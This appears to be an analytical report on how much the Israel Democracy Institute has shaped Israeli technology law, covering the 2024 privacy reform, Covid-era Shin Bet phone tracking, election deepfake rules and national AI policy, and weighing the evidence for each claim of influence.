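# The Israel Democracy Institute's influence on Israeli technology law, and its critics

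## What is the Israel Democracy Institute, and who else advises on Israeli technology law?

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is a non-profit research centre in Jerusalem. Its researchers study Israel's political system, propose changes to it, and try to persuade legislators, officials and judges to adopt them. Arye Carmon founded the institute in 1991, and it also counts the American donor Bernard Marcus and the former US secretary of state George Shultz as founders. Yohanan Plesner has been its president since 2014. The institute calls itself nonpartisan, which its critics dispute. In 2009 the state awarded it the Israel Prize, the country's most prestigious public honour, for lifetime achievement.

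The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Report* for 2025 lists its aims as strengthening the values and institutions of Israel as a Jewish and democratic state, building cohesion among the country's communities, and improving government performance so that the public trusts the government more. The institute has five research centres. The Center for Democratic Values and Institutions handles technology law, along with the institute's much more visible work on the courts and the constitution.

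By its own unaudited figures, the institute had revenue of $13.4 million for its 2025 activities. Grants made up about 96% of that, and more than half of the total was not tied to a specific project. Most of the donors it lists are American foundations and families. The centre that houses the technology programme spent $1.9 million, but this also covered constitutional work, so the technology programme itself spent less. Government relations cost $1.2 million, and communications and international strategy cost $1.1 million, so the institute spends more on promoting its proposals than on the centre that writes the technology ones. The institute names eleven senior fellows in its report but gives no headcount.

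In 2025, the institute also counted 163 appearances before committees of the Knesset (Israel's single-chamber parliament), 159 publications and expert opinions, and 668 meetings with politicians, officials and civil society leaders. These totals cover every subject the institute works on, from military conscription to solar panels. They are good evidence that its people have access to policymakers, but they don't show whether that access affects policy.

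### The technology programme

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a senior fellow with a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University, heads the Democracy in the Digital Age programme. According to her Israel Democracy Institute biography, in 2018 and 2019 she led a team from government, industry, universities and civil society that drafted a new privacy law for Israel. She published a Hebrew book on regulating artificial intelligence in July 2023. She also wrote the code of ethics for Israel's public broadcaster, sits on the state's Supreme Council of Archives and contributes monthly to the business magazine TheMarker. So some of the institute's access on technology issues may be hers personally, and she would probably keep it if she worked elsewhere.

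Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz, a senior researcher, wrote her doctorate at the University of Haifa on how to regulate cybersecurity. The Israel Democracy Institute's profile *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz* says she took an active part in drafting the same privacy proposal and opposed using the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. Amir Cahane, another researcher, specialises in surveillance law.

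In 2025 the technology programme completed a proposal for regulating social media platforms and a study of AI in the workplace. It also mapped digital risks to the 2026 election, studied how parties' use of voter data fits with Israel's new privacy legislation, and gave legal opinions on a broadcasting bill. The Israel Democracy Institute's report on that year lists no statute or regulation that the programme changed. In the same report, the institute does claim influence in another area, counting 28 citations of its research in a single High Court ruling on municipal taxes. The technology programme may simply have spent 2025 on studies, since the large privacy reform, Amendment 13, had passed the year before.

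### How a bill becomes law, and where an outsider can act

A government bill starts as a draft inside a ministry. According to an Israel Democracy Institute study of this stage, researchers had followed Israeli legislation only from when a bill reached the Knesset and had ignored how ministries wrote it. That is a serious gap for tracing influence, because officials may have settled much of the wording before the bill reaches the Knesset.

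A private member's bill goes through more stages than a government bill. Under the Knesset's *Private Members' Bills* rules, any member who is not a minister or deputy minister may submit one, written as a law and with an explanatory note. The bill then normally waits 45 days, while the Ministerial Committee for Legislation, a group of cabinet ministers, decides whether the government will support it. The Israel Democracy Institute has recommended that members whose bills fail there should be able to argue their case before the ministers, which suggests that the committee's decision can matter a great deal. Next, the full Knesset holds a preliminary reading, at which it either drops the bill or sends it to a committee to prepare for its first reading.

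From the first reading on, both kinds of bill follow much the same path. After that vote, a committee reviews the text and may make changes within the bill's subject. Members then vote on each article in the second reading and on the whole bill in the third. Under the rules in the Knesset's *The Second Reading and the Third Reading*, the second reading can begin as early as the day after members receive the committee's version, or sooner if the House Committee agrees. Late changes can therefore become law with little time for anyone outside the committee to notice them.

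Most private bills never become law, so it is harder for a think tank to get a model bill passed than to write it and find a member to submit it. Members proposed 6,600 bills in the 20th Knesset (2015 to 2019), and fewer than 10% became law, according to The Algemeiner (2023). A former Knesset employee wrote in *Basic Law*, an undated Jerusalem Post column, that only about 20% of private bills reach a preliminary reading and about 5% pass.

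Drafting such a bill still leaves the clearest evidence of influence, since anyone can compare the think tank's text with the member's bill and the statute. An outside body can also respond to a ministry's consultation while officials are still choosing their approach. Its submission shows what it asked for, but the ministry may never explain a later change of course, and a dozen other groups may have asked for the same thing. The evidence from committee work is clearer than that from consultations but less clear than that from drafting a bill. The Knesset keeps protocols of committee sessions, so a reader can sometimes see that a researcher proposed a phrase and the chair accepted it. More often, several speakers press the same point and the committee's lawyers come back with a new text.

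The press is the remaining route of influence and the hardest to trace. The Israel Democracy Institute regularly publishes opinion pieces on its *AI & Tech* page, many of them by Shwartz Altshuler. In one, she responded to a fabricated image of two politicians that the Likud party had posted, and called for urgent steps to prohibit such material. Articles like this can bring a subject to a minister's attention, but showing that one did would usually require the minister to say so.

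### Five grades of evidence

"Influence" can mean anything from writing a clause to having agreed with it all along. The following grades keep those claims apart.

1. **Enacted wording.** Language that the institute wrote appears in a law in force, and the documents show that it came from the institute.
2. **Wording in a failed bill.** A bill contains the institute's language, but the Knesset did not pass it.
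3. **Documented part.** Protocols, official reports or outside accounts show that the institute helped to shape a provision, though others wrote it or shared in the work.
4. **Matching outcome.** The law or policy came out as the institute wanted, but other causes would have been enough to produce it.
5. **Contrary outcome.** The decision went against the institute's position.

The order does not exactly match importance. Wording in a failed bill proves authorship but does not change the law, while a documented part in a provision that passed may have affected millions of people. The institute may also have partly succeeded when a law it opposed was passed, if its objections made the law somewhat milder, but that needs separate proof.

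Two of the institute's claims about laws outside technology show why these distinctions are needed. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that, "following sustained engagement" in committees and elsewhere, legislators amended a counterterrorism bill to require senior approval before the police open certain investigations. Without a protocol linking the amendment to the institute, this is a matching outcome, because "following" shows only that the amendment came later. The evidence is firmer for the second claim, about the unit that investigates police misconduct, because an official committee's report cited the institute's research team. The institute also says that the bill "underwent significant revisions" before its first reading, but it does not identify which revisions were its own. The Knesset then passed a version in 2026 that is now on a list of laws for repeal.

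### Other bodies that advise on technology law

The institute has company in this field, and the other bodies differ in how they try to change the law.

| Body | Type and backing | Main technology work | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPF-Israel, formerly the Israel Tech Policy Institute | Policy centre in Tel Aviv; Israeli arm of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit that draws on company and foundation money | Privacy guides, comparisons with foreign law, comments on regulators' drafts | Claims a contribution to professional debate, no change in law |
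| Tachlith | Israeli policy institute | Joint reply to the 2022 consultation on AI policy | Contrary outcome on its main request, a national AI regulator |
| Federmann Cyber Security Research Center | Academic centre at the Hebrew University | Research on cyber law; co-author of the same reply | As for Tachlith |
| Association for Civil Rights in Israel | Donor-funded human rights organisation | Court petitions on surveillance and privacy | A petitioner in the case that led the High Court to restrict Covid phone tracking in 2021 |

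FPF-Israel is the closest to the institute in subject but much narrower in scope. FPF-Israel's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) mainly covers the group's explanations of Amendment 13, including a table of violations and sanctions, and its comments on two drafts concerning consent and AI systems. The group argues that Israeli law relies too heavily on informed consent and should recognise other grounds for processing personal information. It hopes that its work "may assist policymakers", but does not claim credit for any clause. It is also small. FPF-Israel (2024) credited all of that year's reviews, briefs and analyses to one senior fellow, Rivki Dvash. The group's publications show no equivalent of the institute's million-dollar government relations budget.

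The influence of the Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center is easier to judge, because they asked for something specific. In October 2022 the Ministry of Innovation and the Ministry of Justice invited comments on a draft AI policy that left each regulator to handle AI in its own sector. Tachlith and Federmann replied jointly that this would produce overlaps in some places and "black holes" in others. They wanted a national regulator with binding authority over the sectoral ones, but not a single law for the whole economy, and they cited a 2018 draft law on cyber defence as a precedent. The policy the ministries issued in December 2023 was non-binding and kept the sectoral approach, so it did not adopt their main proposal.

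Federmann and the institute also have people in common. Cahane has held a research post at Federmann as well as his position at the institute, and Yuval Shany, a senior fellow at the institute, has directed Federmann's law programme. When both bodies take the same position in a consultation or a committee, they may not be giving two independent expert opinions. There is nothing improper in this, as Israel has few specialists in surveillance law and they tend to know each other.

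The Association for Civil Rights differs from the institute mainly in method, as it petitions the courts, while the institute usually works through drafting and advice. The association's part in a result is comparatively easy to document, because a petition names the petitioner and the judgment sets out the arguments and which of them the judges accepted. Drafting and advice reach far more decisions, including ones that no court would ever hear, but leave much less of a record. The association's influence is therefore better documented, but not necessarily greater overall.

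### The Knesset elected in 2026

The institute now faces a different parliament. Israelis voted on 27 October 2026, and members of the 26th Knesset took their oaths on 10 November with no new government in place (Scheer, *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government*, 2026). The parties opposed to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu won 67 of the 120 seats, including 19 for Arab parties, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Democrats-led Knesset committee to combat Netanyahu's judicial overhaul*. On 6 December their candidate, the former general Gadi Eisenkot, told the president that he would present a government, which gave him a week to win the Knesset's approval. Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026) reported that he worked until the last moment to prevent defections.

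The post most relevant to technology law is the chair of the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee, which revised the privacy reform clause by clause. Coalition terms announced in late November would give that committee to the Democrats, a party committed to undoing Netanyahu's judicial overhaul, according to The Levant Files' *Israel's Government Race* (2026). The Levant Files is a small outlet, and the deal still depended on a government taking office. A Democrats member, Gilad Kariv, already chairs a special committee on repealing parts of the overhaul. Baruch (2026), in *Democrats MK steps back from chairing committee*, reported that Kariv would not preside over the bill on the attorney general's powers, because the attorney general had not yet decided whether to prosecute him over an alleged leak.

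The institute's researchers made 163 committee appearances in 2025 under the old coalition, so a hostile majority had not shut them out. Their access may since have improved, because the institute also opposed the overhaul, but so far that is a guess. A friendlier chair could make the committee more likely to act on their proposals. The new Knesset also has members with experience at conservative think tanks. Ettinger, Freid and Halabi (2026), in *47 new lawmakers enter the Knesset*, picked out David Peter of Likud, a former researcher at the conservative Kohelet Policy Forum, and expected him to play a prominent role on committees.

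The change of majority also makes influence harder to measure. The institute gave opinions on the broadcasting bill in 2025, and the outgoing Knesset passed a broadcasting law in 2026. In the institute's *Repealing Legislation in the Newly Elected Knesset*, published on 29 November, Tamar Hostovsky Brandes wrote that this law weakened oversight and journalistic standards and increased the government's influence over television ratings and state advertising. A bill to repeal it has passed its preliminary reading. She also warned against repealing laws at a pace that damages the legislative process, so the institute is not supporting the new majority uncritically. If repeal succeeds, the outcome will fit the institute's criticism of the law, but the election alone would be enough to explain it.

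## How much of Israel's privacy reform came from the institute?

Most of Amendment 13 to the Privacy Protection Law came from the Ministry of Justice, which had been working on its main parts since 2011. The Knesset passed the amendment in August 2024, and it took effect a year later. The institute had written a competing text that would have replaced the whole law, and the boldest parts of that text are still not law. But the institute's researchers helped shape some of what the Constitution Committee added to the ministry's bill.

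The fullest account of this work is Aridor Hershkovitz's *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (2026), which the institute published. She attended nearly all of the committee's sessions, but she works for the institute and so has a stake in how its role is judged. She cites the committee's protocols by page, which lets others check her account, and she claims little credit for the institute. The committee's legal adviser, Naama Menahemi, commented on the study before it was published.

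### The 2019 draft and Kariv's bill

The 1981 law has one chapter on classic privacy, such as eavesdropping or reading someone's letters, and another on computer databases. The Knesset amended it in 1996 and 2007, then made no substantial change for 17 years. In the meantime the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many other countries have used as a model.

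In May 2016 the institute and Haim Ravia, a cyber lawyer in private practice, convened the expert team behind the institute's draft privacy law. *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779* (Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler, 2019) summarises the draft in English and proposes that the Knesset repeal the 1981 law and replace it with a new one.

They mainly objected to the 1981 law's reliance on consent. Under that law, an organisation generally needs a person's consent to infringe their privacy. They argued that this protects people badly, because most people don't read terms of service and nobody can foresee every later use of their data. One person's consent can also expose others, as when someone joining a social network hands over a contact list. The draft therefore listed several legal bases (grounds that make it lawful to process personal information) and put consent last. It also let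 people withdraw consent at any time, which would push companies to rely on it only as a last resort.

The draft would also have abolished database registration, created new rights for individuals, applied the law to foreign companies and ended the security services' blanket exemption. Much of this followed the GDPR. The draft's enforcement powers came from the government's 2018 bill, with changes to fit Israeli consumer law. Similar wording in the draft and Amendment 13 may therefore reflect only a shared source.

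In 2022 Gilad Kariv, now a member of the Democrats, submitted a private member's bill to bring Israel's privacy law closer to European rules. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, the institute's draft was the bill's main basis. She makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't compare the two texts there. It is plausible because, by her account, Kariv's was the only bill since 2007 that tried to overhaul the whole law. The bill did not pass, so even if she is right, the institute's wording did not become law through it.

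She makes a weaker claim about Amendment 13, writing only that the draft helped people in some of the committee's discussions understand what the law needed.

### The ministry's bills

In 2011 the government proposed stronger powers for the Privacy Protection Authority, the unit in the Ministry of Justice that enforces the privacy law. When the Constitution Committee discussed the bill in June 2012, its chair, David Rotem, wanted the ministry to bring all its privacy amendments at once. He complained that officials had a talent for dragging out legislation for years. The Knesset dissolved that October and the bill lapsed. The government submitted a very similar bill in early 2018, but that Knesset dissolved before the committee could discuss it.

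In January 2022 the government combined these enforcement powers with a 2020 proposal to update the law's definitions and reduce registration. The combined bill became Amendment 13. Aridor Hershkovitz calls the bill fairly thin, and the committee added a good deal to it. The table compares the main changes with the ministry's bill and the English summary of the institute's draft.

| Subject | Rule after Amendment 13 | In the ministry's 2022 bill? | In the institute's 2019 draft? |
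|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Any data about a person who is identifiable with reasonable effort; the old law had a short list of types, such as health and beliefs | Yes, in similar words | Yes |
| Database registration | Only for public bodies, and for data brokers with data on more than 10,000 people; some other holders of sensitive data must notify the Authority | Yes, on different terms | No, the draft abolished it |
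| Privacy protection officers | Mandatory for public bodies, data brokers and some other organisations | No | Yes |
| Exemplary damages | Up to 10,000 shekels without proof of harm, for certain violations | No | Not in the summary |
| Limitation period | The special two-year limit on privacy lawsuits is gone; the ordinary limit is seven years | No | Not in the summary |
| Fines | The Authority can impose them itself, and some depend on the size of the database | Yes | Yes, adapted from the 2018 government bill |

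The privacy protection officer was the only provision in the institute's draft that was missing from the ministry's bill, so it is the best place to look for the draft's influence on the statute.

### The institute in the committee room

The committee began work on the bill on 4 December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, and continued for about eight months. Its chair was Simcha Rothman of the Religious Zionism party, a leading sponsor of the judicial overhaul that the institute opposed.

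The ministry wanted a partial amendment first and a fuller one later, while the Authority mainly wanted its new powers quickly. Rothman's committee tried to bring the law as close as possible to European rules. It also worried about burdening small businesses, and that the regulator might have too much discretion over companies and be too weak against other parts of the government. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, Rothman was often the only Knesset member in the room. This meant an outside expert had few politicians to persuade, but so did every official and company lawyer who attended.

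Four days before the first session, the Israel Democracy Institute (2023) sent Rothman a detailed letter. Its central demand, repeated from June, was that the Knesset pass the bill together with new rules on when organisations may process personal information. It also asked the committee to drop the concept of a "database" and abolish registration. The institute argued that under the ministry's proposal, a start-up might collect data on hundreds of thousands of people before learning whether the Authority considered its product lawful, and that investors would be unlikely to accept that risk.

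On 6 December Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) sent the committee a comparison of the bill's main definitions with those in the EU, Canada, California and Australia. They added that their earlier positions had not changed.

The committee rejected the institute's central demand and kept both the "database" concept and a narrower form of registration. But the law matched the institute's requests on some smaller points. For example, the ministry's bill restricted the unauthorised use of information from a database, "including" knowledge of a person's private affairs that was not "information". The institute found this phrase unclear and asked the committee to delete it. It also wanted the law to use the word "processing" throughout, where the bill switched between that word and "use". The enacted clause omits the phrase and uses only "processing". Aridor Hershkovitz does not credit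 the institute's letter for either change, so the letter may not have caused them.

It is harder to tell how much the institute influenced the definition of personal information. The ministry's bill covered people identifiable by "reasonable means", but the law as passed uses "reasonable effort", the phrase in the English summary of the institute's 2019 draft. The law also gained a list of examples, such as location data and online identifiers, that closely follows the GDPR. The institute had sent members the GDPR's definition five days before they discussed the subject on 11 December.

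This is not proof. The summary is a translation, and a translator could have written "reasonable effort" for either Hebrew phrase. Most of the specialists in the room also knew the GDPR's text. The basic idea was older than the institute's draft, too. A Ministry of Justice expert team proposed a similar definition in 2007, according to the comparison by Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler.

The clearest individual contribution concerns the limitation period. According to the protocol that Aridor Hershkovitz cites, she pointed out to the committee on 6 February 2024 that the bill would let the Authority keep sample data for three years to complete an inspection, while an ordinary person had only two years to sue over an invasion of privacy. A lawyer from the private sector objected that companies could not plan seven years ahead under such vague rules. Rothman did not see why a victim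 of a privacy violation should have less time than a victim of medical negligence, and the committee repealed the special two-year limit.

The institute had a documented part in the change but was not solely responsible for it. Knesset members had proposed longer limitation periods in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and the committee also wanted to strengthen private lawsuits for its own reasons.

### The privacy protection officer

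A privacy protection officer is someone inside an organisation who advises it on privacy law and works to make sure it complies. The institute's 2019 draft required companies that process personal information to appoint one, and the ministry's 2022 bill did not. The protocols, as Aridor Hershkovitz reports them, show that others were involved too, although the two texts alone would suggest that the idea came from the institute.

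At the first session, a lawyer from the Privacy Protection Council, a public advisory body, argued that such officers were important. The committee took up the idea when it discussed the older post of "database manager". The ministry's representative replied that it belonged in a later reform, but the ministry gave way after Rothman insisted on including it now. He wanted to keep up with foreign rules and feared that Israel would become a "backyard" for privacy violations.

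Before the committee debated a text, Menahemi held several online meetings with academics, private lawyers, researchers including Aridor Hershkovitz, and lawyers from the ministry and the Authority. The officials had wanted the new officer to replace the existing information security officer, but they dropped the plan after most of the other participants objected strongly. Aridor Hershkovitz credits the group and does not say which participants persuaded the officials.

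The ministry and the committee's lawyers then published a proposal with numerical thresholds. For example, an organisation would need an officer if it held especially sensitive data on at least 200,000 people. Rothman's committee thought such rules could impose costs where the risk was small. A city that gave a contractor a list of phone numbers for a short survey might end up with four officials responsible for the same data. Private lawyers and civil society groups preferred criteria like the GDPR's, which are based on what an organisation does with data. The ministry and the Authority replied that numbers were easier to enforce, while vaguer criteria would leave much to the Authority's interpretation.

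The final version combined the two approaches. Public bodies, their data contractors and larger data brokers must appoint an officer. Other organisations must also appoint one if their main business involves monitoring people, or processing especially sensitive data, on a large scale. To limit the Authority's discretion, the committee barred it from fining most private organisations for having no officer, but appointing one can reduce a fine for another violation by 10%.

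The institute was one of many contributors to this provision. It had proposed such an officer four years earlier, and its researcher took part in the preparatory talks. The detailed wording comes more from the GDPR and the bargaining in committee than from the 2019 draft, and the soft duty reflects Rothman's suspicion of regulators. The GDPR had also made the idea so familiar that someone would probably have raised it without the institute.

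### What else drove the reform

The EU was probably a larger influence than any Israeli organisation. In 2011 the European Commission recognised Israel's privacy law as adequate, which lets companies transfer personal data from Europe to Israel easily. By 2019 the Commission was reviewing that status, and Israel risked losing it as European law moved ahead. Israel's promise to pass Amendment 13 mattered in the talks, and the Commission confirmed the status in January 2024, only about six weeks after the committee started work. The review can explain much of the pressure to pass a law, but less well why the committee later added particular provisions, such as the repeal of the limitation period.

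The war made the bill more urgent, which helps to explain its timing and why a Knesset occupied with the fighting spent months on privacy. Israel's National Security Council asked the committee to take up the bill during the war, and in its November letter, the institute also cited cyberattacks that aimed to leak Israelis' private data.

Many of the additions came from Rothman and the committee's legal advisers. They took exemplary damages from consumer law, partly so that people could sue public bodies that the Authority found hard to fine. They also let organisations ask the Authority for an opinion in advance, and required the Authority to seek a court order to stop unlawful processing. Private lawyers also persuaded the committee to delete a clause on access to databases because newer security regulations already covered the subject.

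The institute and FPF-Israel both want Israeli law to recognize legal bases beyond consent for processing personal data, so if it later does, the change would not necessarily be the institute's work.

### What the institute did not get

Many of the institute's requests have not been met. The table lists the main ones from Aridor Hershkovitz's March 2026 study, most of which were already in the 2019 draft.

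| Request | Position after Amendment 13 |
|---|---|
| Legal bases beyond consent | Consent is still the main way to make an infringement of privacy lawful |
| Right to erasure | Limited to cases such as inaccurate data and direct-mail databases |
| Right to move one's data to another service | Not added |
| Right to an explanation of automated decisions | Not added |
| Protection for all personal information, whether or not it is in a "database" | The database threshold remains, and small contact lists can fall outside it |
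| Application to foreign companies that process Israelis' data | Not added |
| Permission to use data for purposes similar to the original one | The stricter rule remains |
| Notice to people when an organisation gets their data indirectly | Organisations must give notice only when they ask the person for the data |

The first request matters most because its failure blocked others. The committee wanted organisations to notify people even when they got the data from another source, as the GDPR generally requires. The ministry and private companies objected that the law did not yet say when such processing was allowed without consent. A wider duty would have forced organisations to disclose practices whose legality was unclear, and the committee dropped the proposal. Aridor Hershkovitz argues that the reform has made this problem worse in one respect. The law now applies to far more data,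 and the Authority can impose fines, but the rules on what organisations may do with the data are still vague.

The ministry had defended its two-stage approach since at least 2020. In that year's proposal, it said that legal bases and individual rights required a delicate balance between competing interests, and that it did not want to delay bills that were urgent and ready. It promised a second proposal on these subjects within months. In the committee, officials called this future reform "Amendment 15" and left difficult questions for it.

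The approach probably prevailed because the ministry controlled the drafting and had not published a text for the second stage. The committee could add an officer or repeal a time limit, but rewriting the basis of the whole law during a war was a much larger job. Delay was also risky because two earlier bills had lapsed when the Knesset dissolved, the Authority wanted its powers, and Israel had made a promise to the EU. The institute had a full draft ready but could not make the ministry adopt it.

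In March 2026, Aridor Hershkovitz wrote that the ministry had yet to publish a comprehensive proposal for the second reform. The ministry had promised one more than five years earlier. Meanwhile, the Authority has been interpreting the law through its own guidance, including a draft on AI. Any second reform will have to pass the Knesset elected in October 2026.

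## Did the institute change Covid phone tracking, election rules or AI policy?

The institute's influence is less evident in these three areas than in privacy reform. The Knesset approved Shin Bet phone tracking against the institute's advice, and the government rejected its main requests on AI. The institute's strongest claim to influence is on a bill about online election campaigning, which passed a preliminary vote but may have gone no further.

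### Covid phone tracking

A 2002 law gave the Shin Bet access to data from Israeli phone and internet companies, and the service used that data to build a secret database called "the Tool". In Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz wrote that it holds locations, browsing history, and a record of every call and text message, though not their content. During the pandemic, the Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the names and phone numbers of infected people. The service looked for anyone who had been within two metres of them for at least 15 minutes in the previous two weeks. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to quarantine.

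The fullest account of how Covid phone tracking became law is *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (2021) by Amir Cahane, who works for the institute but does not credit it with any of the decisions. He writes that the Shin Bet traced its first two patients in March 2020 on the authority of its own director and legal adviser. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, later found that this had no legal basis.

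On 15 March the government asked the Knesset's Intelligence Subcommittee to approve the tracking. That Knesset was hours from dissolving, and the members refused without a proper discussion. The government instead authorised the tracking overnight by emergency regulations. Several NGOs and activists then petitioned the High Court in *Ben Meir*. On 19 March the judges ordered the tracking to stop within days unless the new Knesset set up committees to oversee it. The Knesset did so, and the new subcommittee approved the tracking for 30 days. On 26 April the court ruled that the government needed legislation to continue, but allowed a few more weeks for drafting.

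The institute's researchers opposed the programme from the start and proposed civilian alternatives. In the institute's *ISA Tracking Should Not Be Resumed*, Shwartz Altshuler called on the Health Ministry to produce a voluntary Bluetooth app within three weeks and fund a campaign to promote it. People without smartphones could choose to wear "smart" bracelets, an idea she took from the National Security Council. She also argued that the tracking worked badly. By the institute's analysis, it had a 12% error rate and found fewer than three in ten positive cases, partly because phone locations are inaccurate inside buildings.

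The government stopped the tracking in June. Shwartz Altshuler welcomed this in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Discontinuing the ISA Tracking*, saying that ministers had understood there were alternatives, "as we have outlined in detail in our document". The halt matched the institute's position, but she offered no evidence that ministers had relied on the document, and there are two other good explanations. Infections had fallen sharply, and the head of the Shin Bet, Nadav Argaman, wanted his agency out. Cahane (2020) wrote in *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* that the government let the powers lapse around 10 June, reportedly at the director's request. Argaman later pleaded with the cabinet not to make the Shin Bet resume tracking. His agency had its own reason to object, because the programme had exposed a database that few senior politicians had known about.

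The pause in tracking lasted about three weeks. Israel Hayom's *Cyber experts* reports that the Knesset voted 51 to 38 for a law restoring the tracking as a second wave began. That law, passed on 1 July, was a stopgap lasting three weeks. A longer law followed on 20 July and was due to run until January 2021. The outcome went against the institute's position on the central question of whether the Shin Bet should do this work at all.

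One clause of the July law did match the institute's proposals. Section 12a required the health minister to offer the public a voluntary civilian contact-tracing technology and promote its use. Cahane traces the clause to a bill by civil society groups and privacy experts, whom he does not name. Without evidence that the institute's researchers helped write that bill, this is another case in which the outcome matched the institute's proposals but its role is undocumented.

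The clause also achieved little. The Health Ministry already had an app, Hamagen. By July, about 1.5 million people had installed it, but a third of them had deleted it. A second version never became popular either. In November the High Court demanded to know why the ministry was not meeting its duty to promote civilian technology.

The State Comptroller's figures later supported the institute's practical objection. Only about 3.5% of the contacts that the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with nearly 24% of those that human investigators identified. Knesset members kept renewing the tracking anyway. The Privacy Protection Authority, a state regulator with a formal role under the July law, opposed the tracking in seven opinions during 2020, also without visible effect. Given that, it is not surprising that the institute failed to persuade Knesset members.

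The courts did more to limit the programme. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, Adalah, Physicians for Human Rights Israel and Privacy Israel challenged the July law. In November 2020 the judges asked why the state should not limit the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with investigators, and in March 2021 they restricted it. Cahane does not name the institute among the petitioners in either case. He says the April 2020 ruling rested on the principle that the Knesset itself must authorise such powers, and he does not mention the judges using the institute's research. He was not trying to trace their sources, so this is only weak evidence that they did not use it.

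In late 2021 Naftali Bennett's government revived the phone tracking in response to the Omicron variant, then dropped it five days later. In a summary on the Israel Democracy Institute's website, Cahane attributes the reversal to a lack of support in parliament. He does not say whether the institute objected this time, and he does not credit it with the reversal.

### Online campaigning and the 2026 election

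Israel's main law on election campaigning dates from 1959. Shwartz Altshuler and Guy Lurie, another of the institute's researchers, wanted to update it for social media. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Knesset Bills Based on IDI Proposals Pass Preliminary Votes*, a bill based on their proposal passed its preliminary reading. The bill aimed to help voters recognise campaign material and know who was behind it, whether a person, a campaign or a foreign state. The researchers did not want regulators to decide what was true.

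This press release is undated and doesn't include the bill's number or sponsor, so it is unclear when the vote took place or what later happened to the bill. The institute is also the only source for the claim that the bill was based on its proposal. If the bill failed and its text matches the proposal, it belongs in the second grade, wording in a failed bill.

Part of the idea did become law at some point. In the *Elections (Propaganda Methods) Bill* (Ginzburg, 2026), Knesset member Eitan Ginzburg proposed that advertisers on social media also disclose the location of the account they used. The law already required contact details, so some advertisers had to identify themselves, as Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie had wanted. Unless someone can trace the wording of that requirement to them, it matches what they wanted but doesn't show that they influenced the law.

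Ginzburg's bill would also have required advertisers to label election advertisements that AI had created or materially changed, if a reasonable person might take them for real. The Knesset passed a labelling requirement in 2026, but Israel National News reported that the Central Elections Committee, which runs the elections, had initiated that law.

The committee's chair, Supreme Court justice Noam Solberg, published the detailed rules on 26 July. In *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain that a campaign could use a written notice or one of two standard symbols. One symbol was for material made wholly or mostly by digital means, and the other was for altered material. The notice had to stay on screen throughout a video and take up at least 5% of the screen's height or width. Audio had to include a spoken notice at the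 beginning and the end. Campaigns that followed these rules could presume they had met the duty to disclose.

In January, the institute's *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections* (Shapira and Lurie, 2026) set out risks to the vote and ways to deal with them. On 21 June, the institute sent the Constitution Committee an opinion on a broader election bill, with sections on digital campaigning and on extending the transparency rules beyond the election period (Israel Democracy Institute, 2026). Nothing yet links a change in the law to either document. The institute was also not the only one to warn about the elections. The State Comptroller had warned that "the integrity of the elections is in danger", according to Ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*, and the president and the head of the Shin Bet had also issued warnings.

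The labelling duty was also milder than the ban the institute had sought on its *National Elections 2026* page after Likud's fabricated image of Bennett and the politician Yair Lapid. The earlier campaigning bill did not include a ban either and relied on transparency alone.

In individual cases, Solberg did order parties to take material down. He told Likud to remove an edited photo of Bennett and Lapid with the leaders of the Arab parties, and to pay the petitioners 8,500 shekels in expenses, Israel National News reported. He also ordered the Religious Zionism party to remove an AI-made video that appeared to show Gadi Eisenkot shaking hands with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas. The video had a caption about the use of AI, but Solberg ruled that it could still mislead voters, according to Israel National News. These decisions came close to what the institute wanted, but they don't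 show that it influenced him, because they followed petitions, and the petitioner in the Likud case was Bennett, who had his own obvious interest.

This Knesset election was the first under Amendment 13, so parties had new duties when handling voters' data. Every party starts with the voter register and adds information from other sources, which it can use to profile voters and send them tailored messages. In *The Algorithmic Campaign*, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2026) argued that attempts to deal with this in earlier campaigns had failed. They made recommendations to the Privacy Protection Authority and Solberg's committee, and wrote a questionnaire parties could use to check whether they were complying with the law.

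On 4 September, Shwartz Altshuler (2026), in *Extracting Voter Data from Polling Stations in Real Time*, warned about a more specific practice, in which parties learn during election day who has already voted. They can use this information to get their supporters out or to discourage other people from voting. Both publications show that the institute gave timely advice, but it is still unclear whether regulators or parties acted on it.

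### The 2023 AI policy

The institute's submission on AI policy is easier to assess because it can be compared with the government's final text. In *Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Israel*, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology (2022) released its draft policy for public comment on 30 October 2022. The draft took a sector-by-sector approach and relied mostly on voluntary measures.

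The institute replied on 24 December with *Opinion on the Principles of Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Shwartz Altshuler, Freiman and colleagues (2022) praised the ministry's research but disagreed with its main conclusion. They thought a voluntary code could become a "fig leaf", because companies would follow it only while it suited them. A company has its own reasons to make a product reliable, but a firm that sells credit scores may profit from discriminating between customers, and outsiders may be unable to see how its system works. They gave the real example of facial recognition, which large companies such as Microsoft and IBM had stepped back from selling to the police, while Clearview AI carried on.

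They also feared that Israel would become a "backyard" where companies tested systems that other countries had banned. They wanted Israel to adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU's draft AI law, with narrow exceptions for national security. They cited the Covid tracking, for which the state had used a counterterrorism tool for a civilian purpose. They argued that banned AI systems could later spread into civilian life in the same way if the law exempted security bodies too broadly.

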